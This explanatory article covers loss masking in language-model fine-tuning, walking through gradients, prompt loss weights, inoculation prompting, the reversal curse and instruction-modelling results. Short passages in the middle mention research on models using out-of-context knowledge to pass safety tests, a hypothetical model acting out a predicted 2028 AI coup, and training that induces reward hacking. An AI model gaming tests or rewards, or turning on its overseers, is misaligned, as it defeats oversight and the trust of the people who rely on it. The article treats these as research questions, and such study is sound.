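# Loss masking and the comparison of declarative statements with demonstrations in fine-tuning

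## What is loss masking, and how do document training and chat training differ?

Loss masking determines which words of a training text a language model is trained to predict and which it uses only as context. It matters most in fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. When that set consists of conversations, developers commonly train only on the assistant's replies, whereas with documents they train on nearly every word.

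The choice is relevant to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A developer who wants a model to have some trait can train it on texts that state the trait or on examples of the trait in action. Several research groups have reported that models learn different things from the two methods. But researchers usually put the statements in documents and the examples in conversations, so they may change the loss mask along with the content.

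### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, if the model gave probability p to the token that comes next in the text, the cross-entropy loss at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 3.9 when p is 0.02.

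In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) describe a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German. Suppose that after the words "Pangolin answers in" a model gives "English" a probability of 0.30 and "German" 0.02. A gradient step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each parameter, the gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly, and the step moves the parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

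The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. Training pushes the correct token's score up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token, and pushes every other token's score down by that token's own probability. So the score for "German" gets an upward push of 0.98, and the score for "English" gets a downward push of 0.30. Once the model gives "German" a probability of 0.98, the upward push is only 0.02, and further training on that position changes the model little.

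A training text has many positions, and the loss mask says how much each one counts:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

Here L is the loss for the text, T is its number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and x_1 to x_{t−1} are all the tokens before it. p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns. The mask value m_t is a weight, usually 0 or 1, and the list of these weights is the loss mask. Tokens with a mask value above 0 are called trained tokens, and those with a mask value of 0 are called masked tokens. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the loss an average, so a long text does not have a larger loss merely because it is long.

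Setting m_t to 0 removes the loss term for predicting x_t, but the model still uses x_t as context when predicting later tokens.

### One document and one chat

This example treats each word and punctuation mark in the document "Pangolin answers in German." as one token, although real tokenisers would probably split "Pangolin" into pieces. The model predicts the first word from a start marker, which is not shown below.

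| Token | Full-sequence loss | Completion-only loss, document as the reply to an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | 1 | 1 |
| answers | 1 | 1 |
| in | 1 | 1 |
| German | 1 | 1 |
| . | 1 | 1 |
| (end marker) | 1 | 1 |

Full-sequence loss includes every token of the text, as in pretraining. Completion-only loss includes only the reply and masks the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the user's turns. The two are identical for a document with nothing before it. If a sentence from that document were in a system prompt instead, full-sequence loss would still include it, but completion-only loss would mask all of it.

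In the chat example, a user asks Pangolin how it is, and Pangolin replies "Mir geht es gut" ("I am well"). The last column uses a prompt loss weight, a number usually between 0 and 1 that scales the loss on prompt tokens relative to reply tokens.

| Token | Full-sequence loss | Completion-only loss | Prompt loss weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (marker that opens the user's turn) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
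| Pangolin | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| , | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| how | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| are | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| you | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ? | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (marker that opens the assistant's turn) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mir | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| geht | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| es | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| . | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (end marker) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The document trains the model to produce the word "German" after the chatbot's name. Under completion-only loss, the chat trains the model to produce German words in a context that contains the name, but not to produce the name itself. Under full-sequence loss, the same chat also trains the model to write the user's question.

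### How prompt tokens dilute the reply

Because the formula is an average, counting prompt tokens in the loss reduces the reply's share of the weight. In a chat with 90 prompt tokens and 10 reply tokens, the reply has 100% of the weight under completion-only loss, because only its tokens count. Under full-sequence loss all 100 tokens count equally, so the reply has 10%. With a prompt loss weight of 0.1, the prompt's mask values add up to 9 and the reply's to 10, so the reply has 10/19 of the weight, or about 53%.

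Some real datasets have ratios this lopsided. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) lists average lengths for twelve instruction datasets. In Flan V2, which recasts older language-processing datasets as instructions, prompts average 355.7 tokens and replies 31.2, so full-sequence loss would give the replies about 8% of the weight. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared, prompts average 71.0 tokens and replies 357.8, so the replies would get about 83%. Switching between full-sequence and reply-only loss is therefore a much bigger change for Flan V2 than for ShareGPT.

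The prompt's share of the weight in the loss doesn't determine its share of the learning, though. Many prompts open with fixed boilerplate, which the model predicts almost perfectly after a few hundred examples. By the 1 − p rule, those tokens then contribute almost no gradient. They still count in the denominator and so shrink the reply's gradient, but a higher learning rate can make up for that, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, do much of it automatically. Varied prompts that are hard to predict, however, keep pulling the parameters in other directions. Changing the learning rate can't undo that, because it scales the prompt's gradient and the reply's alike.

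### Where the two conventions come from

Masking the prompt is common in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. An early and influential case is Alpaca, a model that a Stanford group released in 2023. Its code, which *Simple solution to training causal LMs with seq2seq objective* (2023) reproduces, joins the request and the response into one sequence and copies that sequence to use as the list of correct answers. It then overwrites the request's part of the copy with a value that the loss function skips. In March 2023, Eric Wang made the same change to a low-cost reproduction of Alpaca in *mask prompt in loss*, hoping to reduce "template artifacts" in the outputs, presumably scraps of the prompt's fixed wording.

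For Tülu, a family of chat models, Wang and colleagues applied the rule to conversations of any length. They put all their datasets into one chat format and computed loss only on tokens between the start of an assistant turn and the marker that opens the next user turn. Their formula multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if the token is in a reply and by 0 otherwise.

Prompts are masked because users write them, so the model doesn't need to. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, expected that training on prompt tokens would mostly help a model generate more instruction data, and that too much such training would hurt.

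The prompt's loss weight can also be set between 0 and 1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this option until January 2024, with a default of 0.01, which in the 90-and-10 example leaves the reply about 92% of the total weight. OpenAI said that a little loss on the prompt could stabilise training when replies were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko later found that the weight does affect models trained on short replies, though apparently not by stabilising training.

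Document training follows pretraining, which has no user and no prompt, and so nothing obvious to mask. Developers who continue pretraining on new material normally keep the same loss. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents and state chosen facts, uses it too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which some false claim is true, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. A language model turns the description into news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then fine-tune a chat model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages with what they call a "pre-training-style loss".

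Slocum and colleagues use a small mask even in document training. They put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, write the loss as an average over a set of supervised positions. They note that for pretraining this set typically includes the entire sequence, while for supervised fine-tuning it covers only the response. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a hybrid. Each training row has a system block that states a fact, followed by a synthetic document about that fact as the completion. The mask covers the system block, so the loss includes the whole document but not the bare statement of the fact.

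Software defaults don't always follow this convention. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to a widely used fine-tuning tool, lists full-sequence loss as the default for plain text in version 1.12.0, from 2026, and completion-only loss as the default for data split into a prompt and a completion. A conversation stored as a list of messages gets full-sequence loss unless the developer turns on a separate option, "assistant_only_loss". Two laboratories using these defaults could therefore train on identical chats with different masks because one stored each chat as a prompt and completion and the other stored it as a list of messages. If a paper reports only that a model was fine-tuned "on chat data", readers can't tell which tokens it was trained on.

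### Descriptions and demonstrations

A description is a declarative statement about a fact or a behaviour, such as "Pangolin answers in German". A demonstration is an example of the behaviour, such as a question followed by a reply in German. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) uses both words this way. Its demonstrations are user questions paired with the replies that the model should imitate. Its descriptions state how the model should reply, and each one is a completion to an empty prompt.

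Alignment researchers first took an interest in descriptions because a model's pretraining data includes papers and articles about how developers test AI systems. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model could use this material to pass a safety test the first time it saw the test, without examples to copy or any mention of the material in the prompt. They called this out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training that does not appear in the prompt. They used Pangolin as a harmless stand-in, to test whether a model that had only read about the chatbot would answer a question as the chatbot would, in German.

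Meinke and Evans imagined a sharper conflict, in which a model reads predictions that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028 and is then trained to behave harmlessly in conversations dated no later than 2023. If deployed in 2028, it might keep behaving harmlessly or act out the prediction. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often.

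By 2026 the interest was also practical. Developers want good behaviour to carry over to situations that no training example covers, and demonstrations are often ambiguous. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on chats that express a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The preference could reflect a taste for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The paper's remedy is to train first on documents that explain the intended reason. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, concluded that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough by themselves. The team now also uses synthetic documents about the company's written principles for its model. If descriptions do teach something that demonstrations cannot, that should affect how developers spend their training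 budgets.

Loss masking complicates comparisons between document training and chat training. Under full-sequence loss, a 500-token article about Pangolin has 500 trained tokens, including every mention of the chatbot's name and trait. Under completion-only loss, the chat with 90 prompt tokens and 10 reply tokens has only 10 trained tokens, and the name is probably not among them. If the model trained on the article later answers questions about Pangolin better, the article's declarative form is one possible reason. Another is that the model was trained to predict the relevant words, and many more words overall. The wrapper (the format around the content) also differs, since the article is raw text and the conversation uses a chat template with role markers.

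This suspicion is strongest when the chat's informative words are in a system prompt or a user's turn. It is weaker for a comparison by Kutasov and colleagues, who rewrote each document as a question about the assistant's values and a reply containing the document's information. They still found that the documents taught facts better. Completion-only loss on such a chat would mask the question but train the model on nearly all of the information.

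## What can a model learn from text it reads but is not trained to predict?

A model can learn to use masked text when it writes a reply, and this can change its behaviour even when the text is absent. Masking only removes the direct training to produce that text. What the model learns from the reply depends heavily on how well it can already predict the reply from the masked text.

### The gradient at a trained position

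The earlier rule, that training pushes the correct token's score up by 1 − p, follows from how models turn scores into probabilities. The score for a token v is called its logit, z_v. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If g is the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_g = -z_g + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

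To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to z_v. The first term gives −1 if v is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second gives e^{z_v} divided by the sum, which is p_v again. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - [v = g]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The list of bracket values for the whole vocabulary is called the one-hot target, so the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. A gradient step moves each logit the opposite way, which gives the pushes in the earlier example: 0.98 up for "German" and 0.30 down for "English".

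The loss mask multiplies this expression by the position's mask value and divides it by the sum of all the mask values:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,v}} = \frac{m_t}{\sum_s m_s}\,\big(p_{t,v} - [v = x_t]\big)$$

At a masked token m_t is 0, so the whole expression is 0, however badly the model predicted that token.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, found the same result for masks inside a reply. They trained only on the "critical" tokens of correct maths solutions, those where every alternative they tried led to a wrong final answer. These made up less than 12% of the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% accuracy on eleven maths benchmarks when trained on these tokens alone, compared with 52.8% when trained on whole solutions. Training on more tokens is therefore not always better, even when all of them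 belong to correct replies.

### How masked text still changes the weights

At each position, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes the logits for the next token and vectors that later positions read through a mechanism called attention. The mask removes the loss on the logits, but later positions can still read the vectors. If the prediction of a later trained token depends on those vectors, the gradient from that token's loss flows back through them.

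For the weights W of one layer, with h_s as the layer's output at position s, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s}\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial W}$$

The network uses the same weights at every position, so their gradient sums contributions from the prompt as well as the reply. A position inside a masked prompt contributes nothing through its own prediction, but it contributes through any later trained token that attends to it. If no trained token follows, its contribution is zero. Under completion-only loss, a user message after the last assistant reply therefore has no effect on the weights.

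Suppose the masked sentence "Pangolin answers in German" comes before the reply "Mir geht es gut". The gradient from the reply adjusts how the model processes the sentence to make the reply easier to predict, but it does not reward the model for writing the sentence.

In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe this route and test whether masked text makes a practical difference. They trained a smaller "student" model to rank tables by relevance to a question, using rankings and written reasoning from a larger "teacher" model. In two of their training conditions, the loss covered only the tokens of the final ranking, but in one of these the prompt also contained the teacher's full reasoning, which was masked. Neither student saw any teacher reasoning at test time.

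The student trained with the masked reasoning scored higher on all eight benchmarks. On the four that differed most from the training data, it led by an average of 5.5 points out of 100. Most of that average came from one benchmark of airline tables, where it led by almost 18 points. On the other three, it led by between 0.5 and 2 points. The result comes from one model, but the two conditions differed only in the masked reasoning, so the reasoning must have changed what the student learned.

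It's harder to say what the student learned, because the teacher's reasoning usually ends by stating the ranking, so the student could have copied the answer during training. The position of the reasoning also mattered. In a second task, ranking text passages, the researchers kept all of the reasoning in the reply but masked it. That student scored 30.3, slightly below the 31.5 of a student trained on the full reasoning. The score rose to 34.2 when they moved the first half of the reasoning into the prompt and removed sentences that gave away the verdict. In exploratory tests on maths problems, Singh and colleagues found instead that training on the reasoning worked better.

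### What each mask trains

The probability of a whole conversation splits into two parts. For a prompt x and a reply y,

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

Full-sequence loss trains the model to predict both the prompt x and the reply y. Completion-only loss trains only log p(y | x), the log probability of the reply given the prompt. Adding a prompt loss weight w trains w·log p(x) + log p(y | x), ignoring the division that averages the loss.

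None of these directly trains p(y), the probability of the reply without the prompt. A model that has learned to reply in German after a certain sentence may also do so without it, but that would be generalisation from one context to another, which the loss doesn't require. This matters when comparing descriptions with demonstrations because researchers usually test the model with the description removed.

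### One sentence in four places

The table shows the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" in four kinds of training text. The last column gives the result one would expect from the loss alone.

| Where the sentence stands | What training makes more likely | What to expect when the sentence is absent |
|---|---|---|
| In a raw document | "German" after "Pangolin answers in" | The model can say which language Pangolin uses. Replying in German takes out-of-context reasoning. |
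| In a masked system prompt, before a German reply | A German reply, given the sentence | Little change, if the model already obeyed the sentence |
| In a trained assistant reply | The sentence, given the user's question | The model can answer similar questions. Replying in German takes out-of-context reasoning. |
| In a user turn, under full-sequence loss | The sentence, as something a user writes, and then the reply given the sentence | The model can complete the sentence. Its use of the fact in replies is uncertain. |

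The raw document mentions German but contains no German text, so a model that later replies in German is doing something the document did not demonstrate.

Training a model to predict a document as the assistant's reply to an empty prompt differs from training it on the document alone only in the chat formatting around the text. If the reply instead answers the question "Which language does Pangolin use?", the model also learns to give the fact in response to that question. A later test question will probably look more like this one than like the opening of an article, so the model should recall the fact more easily.

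Under full-sequence loss, "German" in a user turn gets the same push of 0.98 as in the document if the model starts from the same probability. But the model learns the fact as part of a user's message, and it may or may not use the fact when it writes as the assistant. Under completion-only loss, "German" gets no push, and the sentence affects training only through the reply, as it does in a masked system prompt.

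### When the prompt already predicts the reply

The masked system prompt makes the German words in the reply easy to predict, so training on them changes the weights little. The reply therefore does little to teach the model to speak German, even though it is a demonstration.

Suppose the sentence makes a German opening 95% likely, and treat that opening as a single token. Its loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats using the natural logarithm, and the gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 0.05. Without the sentence, a German opening might have a probability of 2%. The loss is then 3.9 nats and the gradient's magnitude is 0.98, about twenty times as large. The difference is mostly in the first word or two, because once the reply has begun "Mir", German words are likely to follow with or without the sentence.

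*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the effect as the log-probability of a response when the prompt requests some behaviour, minus its log-probability under a neutral prompt. In the German example, the difference is log 0.95 − log 0.02, or about 3.9 nats. The larger the difference, the more the prompt has "explained away" the behaviour, and the less likely the update is to make it a general habit of the model.

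In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples alone also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. OpenAI's fine-tuning service computes loss only on the reply, so the system prompt was masked.

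A prompt can suppress the learning of a behaviour without mentioning it. In a follow-up experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish, with one of these two prompts in front. "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing the learning of capitals. So when a prompt brings up a fact the model has already learned, such as Bob's language, that fact can account for the reply and leave the model less to learn from it.

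There is another possible explanation. The model might simply learn that a certain prompt goes with Spanish, and stop speaking Spanish when that prompt is missing. In that case any fixed sentence should work. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with replies in capitalised Spanish. Another model scored how Spanish the outputs were, from 0 to 100:

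| System prompt in training, removed for the test | Spanish score |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 97.7 |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | 1.1 |
| A sentence about the speed of light | 96.6 |

An irrelevant fact had almost no effect, so the meaning of the sentence matters. In the same study, before any training, prompts asking for malice lowered the average loss on the tokens of a set of malicious replies from 3.70 to 3.36 nats, while neutral prompts raised it slightly, to 3.83. Simple association still plays some part. When Grant and colleagues tested their protected models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining malice also disappeared.

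Their experiments are also relevant to the user-turn placement, because by default they computed loss on every token. The model in the table was therefore trained to predict "You always speak in Spanish." thousands of times, each time followed by a reply in Spanish, but it didn't speak Spanish without the prompt. Training on a description as prompt text was not enough to produce the behaviour, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed sentence produces little gradient once the model has memorised it.

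Grant and colleagues then trained on Spanish translations of ordinary answers, again in capitals, and varied only the mask. Under the Spanish prompt, which described the Spanish but not the capitals, the Spanish score was 0.0 with either mask. But the model kept 35% of its learning of capitals when the loss covered all tokens, and 92% when it covered only the reply.

However, masked guidance doesn't always stop a model from learning the behaviour. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models written instructions for tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house. They then trained each model on its own successful attempts, with the instructions either kept as masked context or deleted. They tested the models without instructions, both before and after training. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded on 39.4% of the household tasks before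 training, 76.3% after training with the instructions kept, and 83.9% after training with them deleted.

Deleting the instructions worked better than keeping them, as expected from the argument about explaining away. But keeping them still gave most of the improvement, even though the model had written these attempts itself with the same instructions in view. When a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs, in the context where it produced them, the gradient p_v − [v = g] averages zero, because each token v is the target g with probability p_v. The model presumably learned from the filtering. About 63% of its attempts had succeeded, and training on only these favoured some of the choices that the instructions had left open, though an instruction like "Answer in German" leaves much less open.

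The gap between the two methods was wider with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With LoRA, the model reached 51.8% with the instructions kept and 80.3% with them deleted. But after full fine-tuning without the instructions, the model referred to guidance that wasn't there in 16.1% of its test runs on the household tasks and 46.0% on an online shopping task. It had learned phrases such as "according to the skills" because it was trained to predict them. Liu and colleagues cut these rates to 4.4% and 3.4% by masking the sentences containing these references, with no significant drop in success.

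### The order of the words

Even when every token of a sentence counts towards the loss, the model learns to predict each token only from those before it. Training on "Pangolin answers in German" teaches the model to predict "German" after "Pangolin", but not "Pangolin" after "German", which is what the question "Which chatbot answers in German?" requires.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the order of names and descriptions in training sentences matters. GPT-3 was fine-tuned on invented facts about 30 celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the description came first in training ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked about the description. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when asked about the name. When the question reversed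 the training order, accuracy was 0.1% or less. After training on sentences with the name first, the model saw the description and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. However, models can easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a comparison of declarative statements with demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, along with demonstrations of most of those instructions. They then tested the models on the questions that had instructions but no demonstrations. When the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", the models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time. When the answer came before the question, they did so less than 7% of the time. Both versions described the same behaviour in almost the same words and came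 with the same kind of demonstrations, but the instructions worked only when their order matched the order in which the model would need the information.

The probabilities explain why. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that a two-token text can be split in two ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

The true probabilities satisfy p(x_1) p(x_2 | x_1) = p(x_2) p(x_1 | x_2). But left-to-right training fits only p(x_1) and p(x_2 | x_1), so the network's estimate of p(x_1 | x_2) may not agree with them. On a simple key-value matching task, left-to-right models scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards.

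*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the reversal curse partly to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training on reversed copies of the text helps if names and similar phrases are kept whole. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed the text token by token, backward accuracy stayed at 0%. They reached 100% accuracy in both directions on the matching task with a different objective, which blanks out a randomly varying share of the text and trains the model to restore it. On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained this way recovered 68% of the names from birth dates, while left-to-right training recovered none.

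Blanking is also called masking, but it hides a word that the model must then predict, whereas a loss mask leaves the token visible and removes the need to predict it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, combined the two. They showed a left-to-right model a copy of a sentence with some words blanked, followed by the full sentence, and computed loss only on the full sentence. On the invented celebrities, this raised backward accuracy from near zero to 45.0%.

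In a variant that never blanked the first entity in the sentence, backward accuracy was 0% on all three datasets tested. The model was still trained to predict that entity in the full sentence, but it could copy it from the first version, so there was almost nothing to learn. The same is true when a system prompt reveals the language of the reply. Including a token in the loss is therefore not enough unless the model has to predict it from the information that a later question will supply.

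Even the successful methods may teach less than they seem to. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for each fact and its reverse, and found the two no more closely linked than some pairs of different facts. They suggest that the model stores the two directions separately. Backward training examples may not be necessary, however. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters reached 50% success on reversal tasks after a change to the training data, without reversed text or a new objective.

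Suppose that in a training chat, a user asks which language Pangolin uses and the assistant replies "German". Completion-only loss trains the model to predict the language from the name. Full-sequence loss also trains it to predict "Pangolin" in the question, but only from the words before it, and "German" comes later. Switching from one loss to the other therefore shouldn't help the model with the reverse question, which gives the language and asks for the name.

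### Four variables in one comparison

An experiment that compares descriptions in documents with demonstrations in chats usually changes four things at once:

| Variable | Descriptions in documents | Demonstrations in chats |
|---|---|---|
| Content | States the behaviour | Shows the behaviour |
| Trained tokens | Nearly all of the text | Usually the reply only |
| Wrapper | Raw text | Chat template with role markers |
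| Amount of trained text | Often hundreds of tokens per document | Sometimes only a few tokens per chat |

The variables are hard to separate because changing one often changes another. Unmasking a long prompt changes which tokens are trained on and increases the amount of trained text. Moving a document into an assistant reply keeps its words in the loss but changes the wrapper.

It's debatable whether content is a separate variable for a system that only predicts the next token. One argument that it isn't is that the loss formula contains tokens, probabilities and mask values, but no term that marks a sentence as a statement or an example. A list of every trained token, the context before it and its weight would describe the training signal completely. On this view, "descriptions teach facts better" is shorthand for a claim about which words the model predicted from which contexts, and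 the word "declarative" adds nothing to the explanation.

The other answer is that content matters because the loss doesn't determine how learning in one context carries over to another. That depends on the network and what it learned in pretraining. The sentences about Spanish and the speed of light had the same position, wrapper and mask, yet the Spanish score was 1.1 with one and 96.6 with the other. This difference could not have been predicted from the mask and the number of trained tokens alone.

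The two answers are compatible, since the first concerns what enters the loss and the second concerns what a researcher can vary. The second is more useful for experiments. If a model still learns something different from documents than from demonstrations when the mask, wrapper and amount of text are the same, the mask can't be the reason. But such an experiment can't match the trained tokens, because a statement that Pangolin answers in German and a reply in German consist of different words. Any measured effect of content will therefore include the effect of those words and their order.

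## Does training on prompt tokens change how instruction-tuned models generalise?

Training on prompt tokens changes how instruction-tuned models generalise, and in most published comparisons it helps a little. The gains are largest when prompts are long and replies are short, apparently because the extra loss stops the model from memorising the replies. These studies measure how well models follow instructions or solve problems, so it is mostly unknown whether models also learn the facts in their prompts.

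Masking the prompt is still normal practice. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model. One was trained on every assistant turn, and the other, which reasons before answering, was trained only on the final assistant turn. Everything else was masked in both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can make the model memorise prompts.

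### Instruction modelling

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an approach they called instruction modelling, in which the loss covers every token of the prompt and the reply except fixed template text such as role markers. They compared it with completion-only loss by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on seven datasets and scoring the resulting models on 21 benchmarks.

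Eighteen of the benchmarks are conventional tests of knowledge, reasoning, translation, maths and similar skills. In the other three, a language model judges open-ended answers. One of these is AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 1.0, completion-only loss | AlpacaEval 1.0, instruction modelling | Mean of 18 tests, completion-only loss | Mean of 18 tests, instruction modelling |
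|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |
| Less Tydiqa | 5.12 | 10.10 | 48.21 | 48.70 |
| Less BBH ICL | 36.20 | 44.15 | 48.28 | 49.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 13.42 | 15.11 | 46.58 | 48.95 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 16.29 | 19.52 | 45.29 | 47.47 |
| LIMA | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |

Training on prompt tokens as well as replies more than doubled the AlpacaEval score on Less MMLU Chat, a set of 13,533 examples with long prompts and short replies. But the better model still lost about nine comparisons in ten. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the score was almost the same with or without training on prompt tokens.

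On the 18 conventional tests, instruction modelling did better with every dataset. However, Llama-2-7B averaged 49.32 on these tests before any fine-tuning, and only the LIMA model trained with instruction modelling beat that. So on these tests the method mostly reduced the drop in scores that fine-tuning caused. Shi and colleagues also found that instruction modelling did better overall with Llama-2-13B and OPT-6.7B.

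The researchers then found two factors that affected the size of the gain. The first was the ratio of prompt length to reply length. Tülu V2, where prompts are about half as long as replies, gained less than a set of science tasks where prompts are almost 25 times as long. The second was the number of examples. When the researchers drew samples of different sizes from Tülu V2 and kept the ratio near 10, the smaller samples gained more. But a small dataset isn't enough by itself, since LIMA is the smallest of the seven datasets and its AlpacaEval score did not improve.

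Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, and their evidence is fairly good. They measured the loss on replies alone for models trained with and without instruction modelling. With instruction modelling, the loss was higher on LIMA's own training examples (1.45 compared with 1.37) but lower on new examples from Tülu V2 (1.17 compared with 1.32). Models trained this way also reproduced less of their training replies. BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 60.96 to 53.94 on Less BBH ICL, though only from 18.15 to 17.30 on LIMA. But the loss figures come from LIMA, where the answers were no better according to the judge, so better prediction of new replies does not always mean better answers.

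Another result suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on the content of the prompts. The researchers also tried NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's input vectors during training. The noise carries no information about the prompts, yet NEFTune raised the AlpacaEval score on Alpagasus Dolly 9k to 31.61, slightly higher than instruction modelling did. NEFTune also beat instruction modelling on Alpagasus Alpaca 5k, but did worse on the other five datasets. Combining the two methods gave a higher AlpacaEval score than instruction modelling alone on six of the seven datasets, so they probably don't work in exactly the same way.

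Restraining the model does not always work, either. A penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original brought the Dolly 9k average on the conventional tests back up from 45.54 to 49.31. But it cut the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the judged benchmark, from 2.28 to 0.04. The model had changed too little to learn to follow instructions.

### How much weight the prompt should get

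Earlier in 2024, Huerta-Enochian and Ko had asked whether a prompt loss weight between 0 and 1 would work better than either extreme. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three versions of the Alpaca data at ten different weights, then scored the resulting sixty models on thirteen benchmarks. Replies are on average 3.27 and 7.83 times as long as prompts in two versions of the data, and 0.08 times as long in the third.

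The weight made a statistically significant difference only for the data with short replies. Performance there rose with the weight and then fell. To spread out the small values, the researchers raised the weight w to the power 0.301 before fitting a curve:

$$q(w) = 0.781 - 4.284\,\big(w^{0.301} - 0.652\big)^2$$

The curve peaks at a prompt-token weight of about 0.24 (where w^0.301 is 0.652). Prompts in this dataset average 179 tokens and replies 15, so at that weight the reply tokens make up about a quarter of the total weight in the loss.

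That single peak is an average over benchmarks that behaved differently. On four benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and short answers, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1, and changing the weight moved scores by less than two percentage points. On the two benchmarks of long answers, scores kept rising until the weight was near 1, gaining around twenty points in total. Six translation benchmarks showed no clear pattern. The best weight therefore depends on what the model must write after training, as well as on its training data. Outside translation, masking the prompt completely was almost always the worst choice for this dataset.

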